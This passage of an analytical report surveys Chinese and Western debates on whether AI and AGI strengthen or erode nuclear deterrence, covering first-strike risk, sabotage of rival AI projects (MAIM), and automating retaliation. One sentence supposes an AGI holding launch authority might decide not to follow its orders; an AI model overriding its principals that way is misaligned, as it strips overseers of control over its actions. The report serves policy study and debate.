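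Jia and Wang then argue that China and the United States already deter each other without nuclear weapons. Each can destroy the airfields, radars, command centres and aircraft carriers on which the other's forces in the western Pacific depend. AI will make drones better at hitting these targets, but drones can't replace them, because a swarm lacks the reach of a carrier and the power of a large radar. Both sides will therefore be able to do more damage without being much better protected, which should make war less attractive to both.

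This seems to have the same problem as the twenty missiles parked in the open. If AI makes airfields and command centres easier to destroy, the side that strikes first may leave the other unable to retaliate. Jia and Wang don't address this directly, though a footnote dismisses theories about the balance between attack and defence as outdated in the information age. They suggest that surviving swarms might one day fight on alone and hit what remains of the enemy, including civilian infrastructure. That would amount to a conventional second strike and solve the problem, but they present it as a long-term possibility.

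Their nuclear argument is stronger. AI can only process what sensors pick up, and some missiles are hard to detect. Drones with conventional warheads can't break a hardened silo. Jia and Wang think there will never be enough drones to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country, or every missile submarine in the ocean. They don't expect drones to intercept ballistic missiles either, since the missiles soon fly too fast and the launch sites are too far away. Retaliation therefore remains possible, and neither side gains by striking first. Another footnote adds that a country with a reliable second strike doesn't need to launch on warning, so its leaders won't have to decide any faster.

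They do allow for accidents. An American underwater drone sent to follow China's attack submarines might seem to be hunting its missile submarines, and China might react as though its nuclear deterrent were in danger. A country whose conventional forces were in decline might also gamble on its nuclear advantage.

### Objections since 2020

If the Pentagon is right that China is moving towards launch on warning, the footnote about that posture is out of date. Jia and Wang also took China's small arsenal, about 290 warheads at the time, as evidence of Beijing's confidence that its weapons would survive an attack. The arsenal has since more than doubled, so by the same reasoning Beijing has become less confident, unless the growth reflects a new main adversary.

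Chinese writers have challenged the argument too. Huang Zhong (2020), a civilian at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, argued in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力*, an article on intelligent weapons and power politics, that a country ahead in AI would be readier to use or threaten strategic nuclear weapons. Huang also argued that a country facing defeat in an intelligentized war might turn to tactical nuclear weapons. Both dangers could arise even if drones could not find hidden missiles. Huang focuses on countries' motives for using nuclear weapons, whereas Jia and Wang judge stability almost entirely by which weapons would survive an attack.

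A July 2021 article in PLA Daily, the PLA's own newspaper, expressed more concern about drones than Jia and Wang did. According to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025), it warned that swarms could get through layered air defences and strike first, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". China Brief also cites a 2022 article by Zhang and Du in its discussion of swarms that attack nuclear launchers, command systems and early-warning systems, so even the optimists had seen the danger. Conventional drones still couldn't break through a silo lid, but the radars and communications China would need to retaliate are softer targets.

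Jia and Wang's point about the size of the ocean is also less reassuring for China than for the United States, which has fourteen operational missile submarines to China's six. Other Chinese analysts point out that underwater drones could wait at the narrow passages submarines use to reach their patrol areas instead of searching the whole ocean. An expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote in December 2024 that China's missile submarines were fewer and worse than those of other nuclear powers.

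The biggest gap in the 2020 article is cyberattack. An enemy that can block the order to fire doesn't have to find a launcher in a tunnel. Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology argued in 2021 that AI-enabled cyberattacks could "paralyze" nuclear systems quickly, leaving little time to establish who was responsible. This would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, especially in a country that launches on warning.

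Some of the optimists' best arguments, however, concern early warning. China Brief describes Chinese work suggesting that AI could screen incoming data and separate false alarms from real ones, which would give leaders more time. The usual reply is that a model needs good examples to learn from, and there are few examples of nuclear attack.

By 2025 Jia and Wang had become more pessimistic. Their article *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (2025), on generative AI and international security, credits ChatGPT with improved logical reasoning and a better ability to solve practical problems. It argues that generative AI makes "cognitive warfare", or attempts to shape what people in another country believe, cheaper and more effective, and that this will inevitably deepen divisions between states and raise the risk of conflict. The article doesn't retract their earlier view, since it concerns a different technology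 and a different route to war. But it complicates Zhang and Du's argument, because a government's warnings would have to pass through the same polluted information channels.

### American AI as the threat

The most detailed case that AI undermines stability is *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025), by Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University. Both are civilians, and the paper is about American AI. They examine crisis stability first, then arms-race stability, which is high when one side's new weapons don't provoke the other into building more.

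Ding and Jiang expect AI to improve American weapons, help the United States find Chinese launch sites and submarines, and strengthen its missile defences. These effects multiply. Suppose 20 Chinese missiles would survive an American first strike and defences would stop a quarter of them, so that 15 arrived. If AI cut the number of survivors to ten and helped the defences stop half of those, only five would arrive. Ding and Jiang think such a shift would make a first strike more tempting. But five nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine many presidents accepting them.

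Some of their evidence is also thin. They describe real American programmes, including work on machine learning for missile defence, but not everything they list is AI. One item is new data storage for the system that sends emergency orders to Air Force units.

Ding and Jiang's argument about escalation depends on people coming to rely on the machine's judgment, not on better weapons. They think this will happen even though the United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Commanders will be short of time, and people tend to accept a system's output uncritically or assume that safety checks from an older system still apply to the new one. Ding and Jiang cite reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to pick out suspected targets in Gaza, whose operators said they did little more than approve its choices.

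Ding and Jiang point out that a nuclear decision system might well be wrong, because there is little data to train it on and an enemy could feed it false radar signals. It might also mistake an attack on a base that houses both conventional and nuclear weapons for an attack on the nuclear ones. Developers who assume China is hostile might build that assumption into the system. This last point is speculative, but the others would apply to any country's system.

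As for the arms race, Ding and Jiang expect China to respond with more mobile and better-hidden missiles, along with drones and electronic warfare. The competition would be hard to limit because private companies develop much of the technology and want to sell it widely. Inspectors would struggle too, because military AI can run in an ordinary data centre and may have changed by the next visit. Even with full access, they might not understand what the model would do.

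Ding and Jiang nevertheless want China to build more military AI. They say that better Chinese early-warning and command systems would improve crisis stability by giving leaders more time to decide and reducing misjudgment. They expect American military AI to have the opposite effects, shortening decision time and causing errors. Their argument has some merit, because leaders who fear losing their weapons in a first strike may be calmer once they can see an attack coming. But Chinese officers are presumably as inclined to trust a computer as American ones. Ding and Jiang recommend that all nuclear states keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and suggest that China encourage these states to give up launch on warning.

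Other pessimists focus on what each side can't know. According to Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), Zhang Dongdong argued in 2022 in *Global Review*, which also published Ding and Jiang, that AI is a "black box", so neither side can properly assess why the other's system makes a decision or predict what it will do next. This adds to the uncertainty in a crisis. A government might not be able to predict its own system either, and it can't reassure a rival about something it doesn't understand.

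Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), civilians at Shanghai International Studies University, argue that AI weakens nuclear deterrence because it spreads easily and is hard to trace. Presumably they mean that a threat to retaliate loses force if nobody can tell who attacked. They make the argument in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, a study of AI in American military strategy.

### Where the writers part

| Writers | Background | Whose AI | Mainly about | Effect on stability |
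|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun (2025) | PLA-affiliated | AI in general | Deterrence in general | Helps, with serious risks |
| Jia and Wang (2020) | Civilian | China's and America's | Conventional and nuclear deterrence | Helps the first, barely affects the second |
| Huang (2020) | Civilian | AI in general | Conventional and nuclear war | Harms |
| Zhang Dongdong (2022) | Published in a civilian journal | Both sides' | Crises | Harms |
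| Liu and Li (2024) | Civilian | American | Nuclear deterrence | Harms |
| Ding and Jiang (2025) | Civilian | American | Nuclear deterrence | Harms |
| Rong and Hu (2025) | PLA | AGI in general | Deterrence in general | Doubtful, no verdict |

Military and civilian writers don't form two camps. Morris and Gao see a debate within the PLA, and Zhang and Du do take a different tone from Rong and Hu, but the two pairs are also writing about different systems. Zhang and Du want AI to help commanders see what is happening and signal to adversaries, while Rong and Hu ask what happens if AGI is allowed to open fire, so an officer could agree with both.

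The main disagreement about human control is over whether AI used to aid human decisions will remain only an aid. Jia and Wang say that AI can process data for strategic decisions, but that many problems between great powers can't be turned into games with clear rules, so people will have to decide. Ding and Jiang agree that people should decide but doubt that they will. If Ding and Jiang are right about how people treat machines, the decision support that Zhang and Du recommend could gradually become the replacement for human judgment that Rong and Hu feared, without anyone authorising it.

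Some Chinese analysts mention giving nuclear weapons themselves more autonomy. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes an analysis that lists three ways AI could be combined with nuclear weapons: improving intelligence and advice, improving command and control, or making launchers more autonomous and better able to strike on their own. The passage describes these options but doesn't recommend that China adopt the third.

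Jia and Wang's optimism and Ding and Jiang's pessimism could both be right if conventional and nuclear forces stayed separate. AI might then discourage a conventional war while making a nuclear crisis more dangerous. But the underwater drone, an example Jia and Wang raised themselves, shows why these forces are hard to keep separate.

Whether an article is about the United States is a better guide to its writer's outlook than military rank. Ding and Jiang, like Liu and Li, set out to explain how American AI affects China, so it isn't surprising that they find it threatening. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, 2026) discusses another American case, the government's decision to phase out an AI company's products after the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Chinese writers say much less in public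 about whether China's own AI might unnerve an American president.

Chinese writers who worry about the United States usually call for more AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, mostly written by people at military institutes, universities and companies. The articles overwhelmingly urged China to adopt military AI, and few were sceptical. The sample leans towards enthusiasts, since people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. The most cited article was about the military potential of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. One of its authors was Hu Xiaofeng, who later co-wrote the PLA Daily article expressing doubts about AGI. In another article from 2016, Hu urged China to hurry, writing of the race for intelligent forces that "once we can't catch up, we may never catch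 up".

The question was still open in July 2026, when Tsinghua University's security centre (CISS) released *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*, a podcast about whether AI will strengthen strategic stability or make miscalculation more likely.

Hardly any of this writing is about AGI. Jia and Wang ruled out the AI of 2020 leading directly to AGI, and Ding and Jiang's examples are sensors, drones and decision aids. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), civilians at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, use the Chinese term for AGI in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), but they apply it to the technology behind large language models. They warn that comparing AI with nuclear weapons hides real differences in the nature of the technologies and their effects on the world, and that Cold War thinking leaves out everyone except China and the United States. Rong and Hu borrowed their idea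 of an ultimate deterrent from nuclear weapons, so the warning applies to them as well.

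## Could possessing AGI deter an enemy by itself?

An AGI lacks most of the features that make a nuclear warhead such a good deterrent, though it could give its owner frightening weapons and might one day endanger an enemy's nuclear forces. Rong and Hu's comparison of AGI with nuclear weapons, which many American writers also make, is therefore a fairly weak reason to think that rivals might be more careful if they knew a country had an AGI but left every decision about war to people.

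### How an AGI could frighten a rival

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from the U.S. Marine Corps University Press, makes one of the boldest versions of the claim. It calls AGI "the ultimate asymmetric weapon" and borrows the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of today's AI to the atomic bomb and AGI to the hydrogen bomb. The argument is mostly about research. If an AI could write one good doctoral dissertation in a month, its owner could run a thousand copies and get a thousand dissertations, some of them on how to improve the AI. The owner could then develop weapons faster than anyone else.

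Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have a similar worry in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A follow-up essay by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, gives missile defences, new drones and crippling cyberweapons as examples of what superintelligence might produce. They think the pace of development matters more than any one weapon, because rivals would always be responding to the last breakthrough. They also think a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

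Most of the argument depends on that last possibility, since a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities doesn't have to give in just because its opponent has better drones. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could make it affordable by automating the engineering. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites would search down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow whatever they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any surviving missiles. Pimpale adds that very accurate warheads could be small enough to kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders less reluctant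 to use them.

Pimpale's key concept is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to counter a weapon with what the other side spent on it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker and cannot keep up. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost the rival $1 million each, the rival would run out of money first.

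The example requires a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's cost, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, which is only enough to break even. Even a tenfold cut may be optimistic. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, producing and launching rockets takes up 31 to 51 percent of spending, and the rest goes on research, development and administration. If AI eliminated those other expenses, total costs would fall to between about a third and a half of what they are now. Pimpale expects production to get cheaper too, partly because components cost so much more than their materials. For example, a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

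### Would AGI end mutual assured destruction?

Several specialists in international security doubt that possessing AGI could deter an enemy by itself. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that a disarming strike involves thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. If an attacker with an AGI had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of a country's 100 mobile launchers and submarines, and those chances were independent, it would destroy all 100 only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it would still miss at least one about 10 percent of the time.

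In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because one software flaw could make every shot fail. That might make complete success more likely, but the attacker would also be risking its own cities on a system it had never been able to test. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked on the podcast *80,000 Hours* whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AI.

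The defender can also respond, often cheaply. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention nets over roads, decoy vehicles, recordings of submarine noise and faster mobile launchers. Fearon suggests that a country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, and repeats a suggestion that China could keep missile submarines in Qinghai Lake. None of this requires an AGI. Pimpale argues, however, that the side with better AI could neutralize each new silo or launcher for less than it cost to build. That might be true of silos, but it seems less likely for defenses like nets, which cost very little.

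AI can help hide targets as well as find them. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI might improve deception and thicken the fog of war. If so, better AI on both sides could leave an attacker less certain about its targets.

The sceptics are less sure about cyberattacks. An AGI that cut the links between leaders and launchers, even for a few hours, might give an attacker time to find and destroy the weapons. Fearon proposes disconnecting nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and Winter-Levy expects governments to use AI to defend them. An attacker would also struggle to test its malware, because a trial on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear war. But neither Fearon nor Winter-Levy can know what vulnerabilities an AGI would find, and secrecy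 makes this the hardest part of the dispute for outsiders to judge.

People also disagree about how good a first strike has to be. The dominant academic view, according to Winter-Levy, is that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's nuclear weapons achieves little, because the remaining tenth would still be devastating. China, with an estimated 620 warheads, would have 62 left. The American government has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the government is right, an AGI could strengthen deterrence even without making a perfect first strike possible, because its owner's threats to escalate would be more credible.

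Speed could matter more than any of this. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened countries adapt. Rivals would notice if someone filled the ocean with sensors, and they would have years to respond. They might not notice a program that got more out of intelligence the United States already collects. From roughly the 1960s to the 1980s, the U.S. Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, though the Americans never came close to being able to disarm it. A sudden leap in AI could create a larger advantage before rivals adapted. That advantage would be very useful in a war, but it wouldn't deter anyone who didn't know about it.

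If retaliation remains possible, having an AGI won't let one nuclear power dictate to another. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat the stronger one. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's and still can't make it give up its nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, conclude that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that everyone will be in danger if it doesn't.

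### An AGI compared with a warhead

Everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does, and a hydrogen bomb destroys a city whether or not the enemy expects it. An AGI's military value, by contrast, might be unclear even to its owner. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) explains that each side in a war tries to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany beat France in 1940 by attacking through the Ardennes, but if the French and British had realised sooner what was happening, they could have cut the German army off. An AGI might have recommended the same attack as the best gamble available, but it could still have failed.

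A government can also test a bomb publicly without making its other bombs less dangerous, but demonstrating an AGI's military abilities tends to make them less effective. If China wanted to prove that its AGI could shut down an American power grid, it would have to break in, and the Americans would then look for the vulnerability and fix it. If it announced the position of an American submarine, the U.S. Navy would change how it hides submarines. Lonergan argues more generally that opacity and secrecy make it hard to signal strength in AI, a counterpart to Zhang and Du's "evaluation dilemma".

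A country could use safer ways to show that it has a capable machine. The political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests that published test results and the amount of computing power a country uses could help others follow its progress (Kreps and colleagues). But an enemy planning a war over Taiwan would want to know how much the machine would help there, which test scores don't measure.

AGI is also easier to steal than a nuclear weapon. A stolen bomb design is of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are slow and expensive to make, whereas a thief can copy a model's files and then needs only a lot of computing power to run it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warned in 2025 that the leading AI companies were far from ready to keep out sophisticated state hackers. An advantage that a rival can copy is a weak basis for deterrence, and the RAND political scientist Karl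 Mueller suggests in the same volume that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put it to better use.

Everyday use of an AGI conflicts with Rong and Hu's definition of an ultimate deterrent, and it is also hard to reconcile with how deterrent threats work. Such threats are conditional, because the owner holds something back as long as the enemy behaves. Nobody would hold back an AGI, whatever the enemy did. Lonergan says that AI is less like nuclear weapons than like electricity, which works by improving other things. No country has deterred another with electricity itself, but many have done so with weapons made in factories that run on it.

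A country could threaten to use AGI in a particular way, such as an AGI-run cyberattack on an enemy's banks. That threat would be easy to believe because carrying it out wouldn't be suicidal, but it would be much less frightening than a nuclear threat. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that countries have had very mixed results using sanctions, cyberattacks or information campaigns to coerce nuclear-armed opponents.

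### What an AGI could help to deter

An enemy has more reason to fear the weapons an AGI helps to build than the AGI itself. Those weapons might persuade it that an attack would fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. In the earlier example, the attacker wanted an island worth 10 points and risked losing 100. If the defender's AGI-designed drones and mines cut the invasion's chance of success to one in five, the expected gain falls to 2 points. Even a one-in-forty chance of retaliation would then deter the attacker, because the expected loss would be 2.5 points. Drones and mines are also easier to display than software.

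Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors would make them easier to hit. Weisiger also expects well-supplied defensive positions to become harder to take. Rong and Hu claimed that AGI favours the attacker. Fearon allows for cases where it might, such as China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Which side benefits probably depends on the place and on who gets the technology first. Weisiger also expects each side to destroy a lot of the other's equipment, so a country with an advanced AGI but few factories might not deter an enemy for long.

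Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and an AGI could do more to intimidate them. Under the broad meaning of *weishe*, this would count as deterrence even if the aim was to make a neighbour give way. But military superiority has limits against these countries too, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

### Why an AGI might provoke an attack

Rong and Hu expected countries to overestimate a rival's AGI. If the AGI is still unfinished, that mistake gives them a reason to attack while they still can. Similarly, Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that American industry far outproduced theirs, but this didn't deter them. They attacked when they did partly because the American navy would soon be much larger.

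Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. A government that expects a rival to dominate the world might attack the rival's data centres with missiles or cyberattacks, or assassinate its researchers. But Winter-Levy points out that leaders know what nuclear war looks like and can only guess what losing an AGI race would mean. That should make them hesitate to risk nuclear war to avoid losing the race.

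Pimpale expects frightened governments to build more nuclear weapons, shorten the time allowed for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. These reactions could make a war more likely even if no one ever became able to carry out such a strike.

Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous because nobody knows how far along anyone else is, and that a faster and more open race could therefore be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes companies and countries careless about safety. Kreps's argument seems to depend mostly on openness, since a fast race in secret would leave countries just as uncertain, with less time to find anything out. Kreps also acknowledges that a country that opened up could lose out if its rival didn't. That risk makes openness hard to start, however fast the race is.

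### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that rivals will want to stop each other from reaching superintelligence first, and they try to build a stable form of deterrence on this, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which is supposed to discourage it from trying. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centres to bombing them. One proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation builds the next.

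MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, but its sabotage would come before the other side had attacked anyone, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. MAIM gives AGI almost the opposite role from the one in PLA Daily's question, because the deterrent is the threat to sabotage an AGI project.

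Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND identified what may be the worst problem with threatening sabotage, which is that a country that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if it carried on and the sabotage succeeded. Suppose the project is worth 100 to the country and would cost another 5 to finish. Even with a 90% chance of successful sabotage, carrying on has an expected value of 5, while stopping is worth nothing. Stopping makes sense only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed or would do other damage as well.

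Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the rival carries on, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might also steer it towards safer ones. If it refused every request for inspection and negotiation, other countries would know what it intended and could consider tougher measures. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to buy time, but as a theory of deterrence it depends on those tougher measures, which could mean war if the rival has nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM's basic threat isn't credible.

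Rivals would also need to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. David Abecassis warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest it would last months or years, and that poor visibility would be dangerous with or without MAIM. They add that deterrence can work without precise red lines. For instance, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

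The power grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice if it went down, whereas a country could begin a recursion inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Its rivals might have to decide, based on a spy's report, whether to bomb it. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend inspections and other forms of verification, which would help, but a country that suspects its rivals of planning sabotage may not want to show them where its facilities are.

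Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is among the critiques that compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that countries could retaliate as reliably or identify an attacker as easily. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, since a project can fail without anyone knowing who sabotaged it. That is true of a single act of sabotage, but less true of their proposed escalation ladder, where early attacks are meant to serve as warnings, because the target has to know who is warning it and what they want. A country that blamed the wrong rival might also retaliate against it.

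Some of the alternatives try to make attacks less tempting. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, a logic similar to moving missiles into tunnels. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want countries to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation, because the threat of sabotage works only if the projects stay vulnerable.

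Whether hardening data centres is wise depends largely on the dispute about mutual assured destruction. If Fearon is right, a country with well-hidden nuclear weapons does not need to stop a rival from finishing its AGI, so hardening the rival's data centres should be fairly safe. If Pimpale is right, the same country might respond to the hardening by attacking before it is complete.

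## Would a retaliatory threat be more credible if a machine carried it out?

A machine would make retaliation more credible mainly when an enemy believes it can kill or cut off the people who would give the order. If enough of them would survive, the threat is usually credible already, and automation mostly adds a risk of launching by mistake. Rong and Hu's claim that a deterrent would be "greatly diminished" if AGI had no authority to fire is therefore too sweeping. An AGI is also a strange choice for carrying out the threat, because it could think about its orders and might decide not to follow them.

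### Why retaliate once deterrence has failed?

A nuclear threat exists to prevent an attack. Schelling (1960) wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the purpose of such a threat is "deterrence ex ante, not revenge ex post". Once the attack has happened, retaliating won't bring anyone back, and it may bring a second strike on whatever is left. An enemy that expects the surviving leaders to be sensible may therefore expect them to do nothing.

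Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, wrote that if an American president's anger abated for long enough, revenge might seem less sensible than making the best of a bad situation (reprinted in Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010). Soviet leaders were not eager to retaliate either. At a 1972 exercise, they heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. When Leonid Brezhnev was then asked to push a button, he "trembled" and wanted to know whether this was definitely an exercise. A Soviet general who was there told the story in interviews that the National Security Archive published in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Brezhnev might still have pushed the button in a war.

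Human retaliation is believable partly because people get angry. An attacker who has just destroyed a country's cities can't count on the survivors to stay calm, and few leaders would risk their own cities on it. To that extent, Rong and Hu were right that human nature matters to deterrence, though the trait that helps here is a desire for revenge, and most people would not want revenge to drive decisions about nuclear weapons.

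Governments have also looked for ways to make their threats depend less on mood. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), Daniel Ellsberg, an American analyst who worked on nuclear war plans, listed four: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up something to forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational. Schelling's best-known example of binding is the American troops in Europe, who were meant to convince Moscow that a war there would involve the United States whether Washington liked it or not. He also mentioned giving the weapons to whoever had the strongest resolve to use them.

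Handing the decision to a machine is a stronger form of binding. In *Out of the Loop*, the American political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) compare it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, and the other driver can see that. A computer doesn't take into account whether a launch would be ruinous unless someone has programmed it to, so an enemy can't hope that the prospect of ruin will stop the launch.

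### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling also described how a threat can work without a firm commitment. Saying "we may retaliate" normally weakens a threat, because the enemy infers that the leader still has a choice and will probably choose peace. But such a threat can still work if the final decision is partly outside the leader's control. Soldiers on high alert can misread a radar screen, a local commander can panic, and a small war can spread in ways that neither government planned. An enemy that starts a crisis has to consider these risks, even if it is sure that nobody in Washington wants a nuclear war.

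A small risk of war can be enough to deter an attacker because the loss would be so large. Suppose the attacker would lose 1,000 points in an all-out war, on the same scale that put the island at 10. A one-in-twenty chance of that war is an expected loss of 50. Schelling saw another advantage in small risks. If the enemy can't or won't stop, a government that threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war can carry out its threat and will probably still avoid war, while one that promised certain war must either start it or lose its credibility.

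But a government can't create the risk just by announcing it. Schelling pointed out how odd it would be to tell an enemy that one was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. The government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as introducing new weapons or widening the fighting.

This weakens Rong and Hu's case for giving a machine authority to fire, since governments can frighten each other a good deal while people still control every weapon. An unreliable machine would also be a threat that leaves something to chance, but a worse one. In the crises Schelling describes, the enemy can lower the risk by backing down, but a faulty machine might be just as dangerous when there is no crisis and the enemy has nothing to back down from.

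### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn described an extreme form of commitment, a device that could destroy all human life and might cost $10 billion. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), a magazine extract, reprints the main passage. The device's owners would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that received data from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set the device off. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, this would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would be killing the entire Soviet population.

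He also described a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", which is closer to what an AGI might do. Its computer would have extensive information about world affairs, and the United States would publish a detailed list of everything the Soviets must not do. If the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, because each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

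Kahn wanted to show where the theory led, and he thought the machine totally unsatisfactory. It would give deterrence the best chance of working, but if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people too automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Putting a person in charge wouldn't help enough, because no country would want to spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world. Many people would find the machine more provocative than anything short of an attack. Kahn had once worried that some colonel would draw up an official requirement for one, and was surprised to find everyone against it. According to Ellsberg, Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built such a system or would.

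Some of these objections apply only to a device that kills everybody. A country could automate an ordinary nuclear arsenal without threatening neutral countries with extinction, but the problem of control would remain. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. A deterrent cannot easily be both inexorable and controllable, because anything that lets its owner stop a mistaken launch also lets an enemy hope that the owner will stop an intended one. Rong and Hu's choice between keeping people in the loop and taking them out is a version of the same problem.

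### When would automation help?

In the island example, the attacker stands to gain 10 points or lose 100, so any chance of retaliation above 10 percent deters it. The figures here are illustrative.

Suppose people control the defender's missiles, and the attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance they would retaliate. The attacker's expected loss is 50, five times what it stands to gain. A machine that was certain to retaliate would raise the expected loss to 100, but the attacker would already have been deterred at 50, so automation adds no deterrence in this case.

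Now suppose the attacker could first kill the defender's leaders, which would cut the chance of retaliation to 5 percent. The expected loss falls to 5, and attacking looks worthwhile. If the defender installs a machine that would fire even if the leaders were dead, and the attacker knows this, the expected loss returns to about 100 and the attacker holds back.

The machine could also launch by mistake. If the chance of that is 0.1 percent each year, the chance of at least one false launch in 30 years is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent. If the enemy builds a similar machine, the combined chance is nearly 6 percent. If people would probably have retaliated anyway, the defender gains nothing by taking this risk. If killing the leaders would have prevented retaliation, the machine might be worth having, but only if it prevents enough wars. Assuming a false launch is about as bad as the war the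 machine is meant to prevent, it has to prevent more than one such war every thousand years. It might not prevent even that many, because most enemies don't want a nuclear war, even if they are able to kill the leadership.

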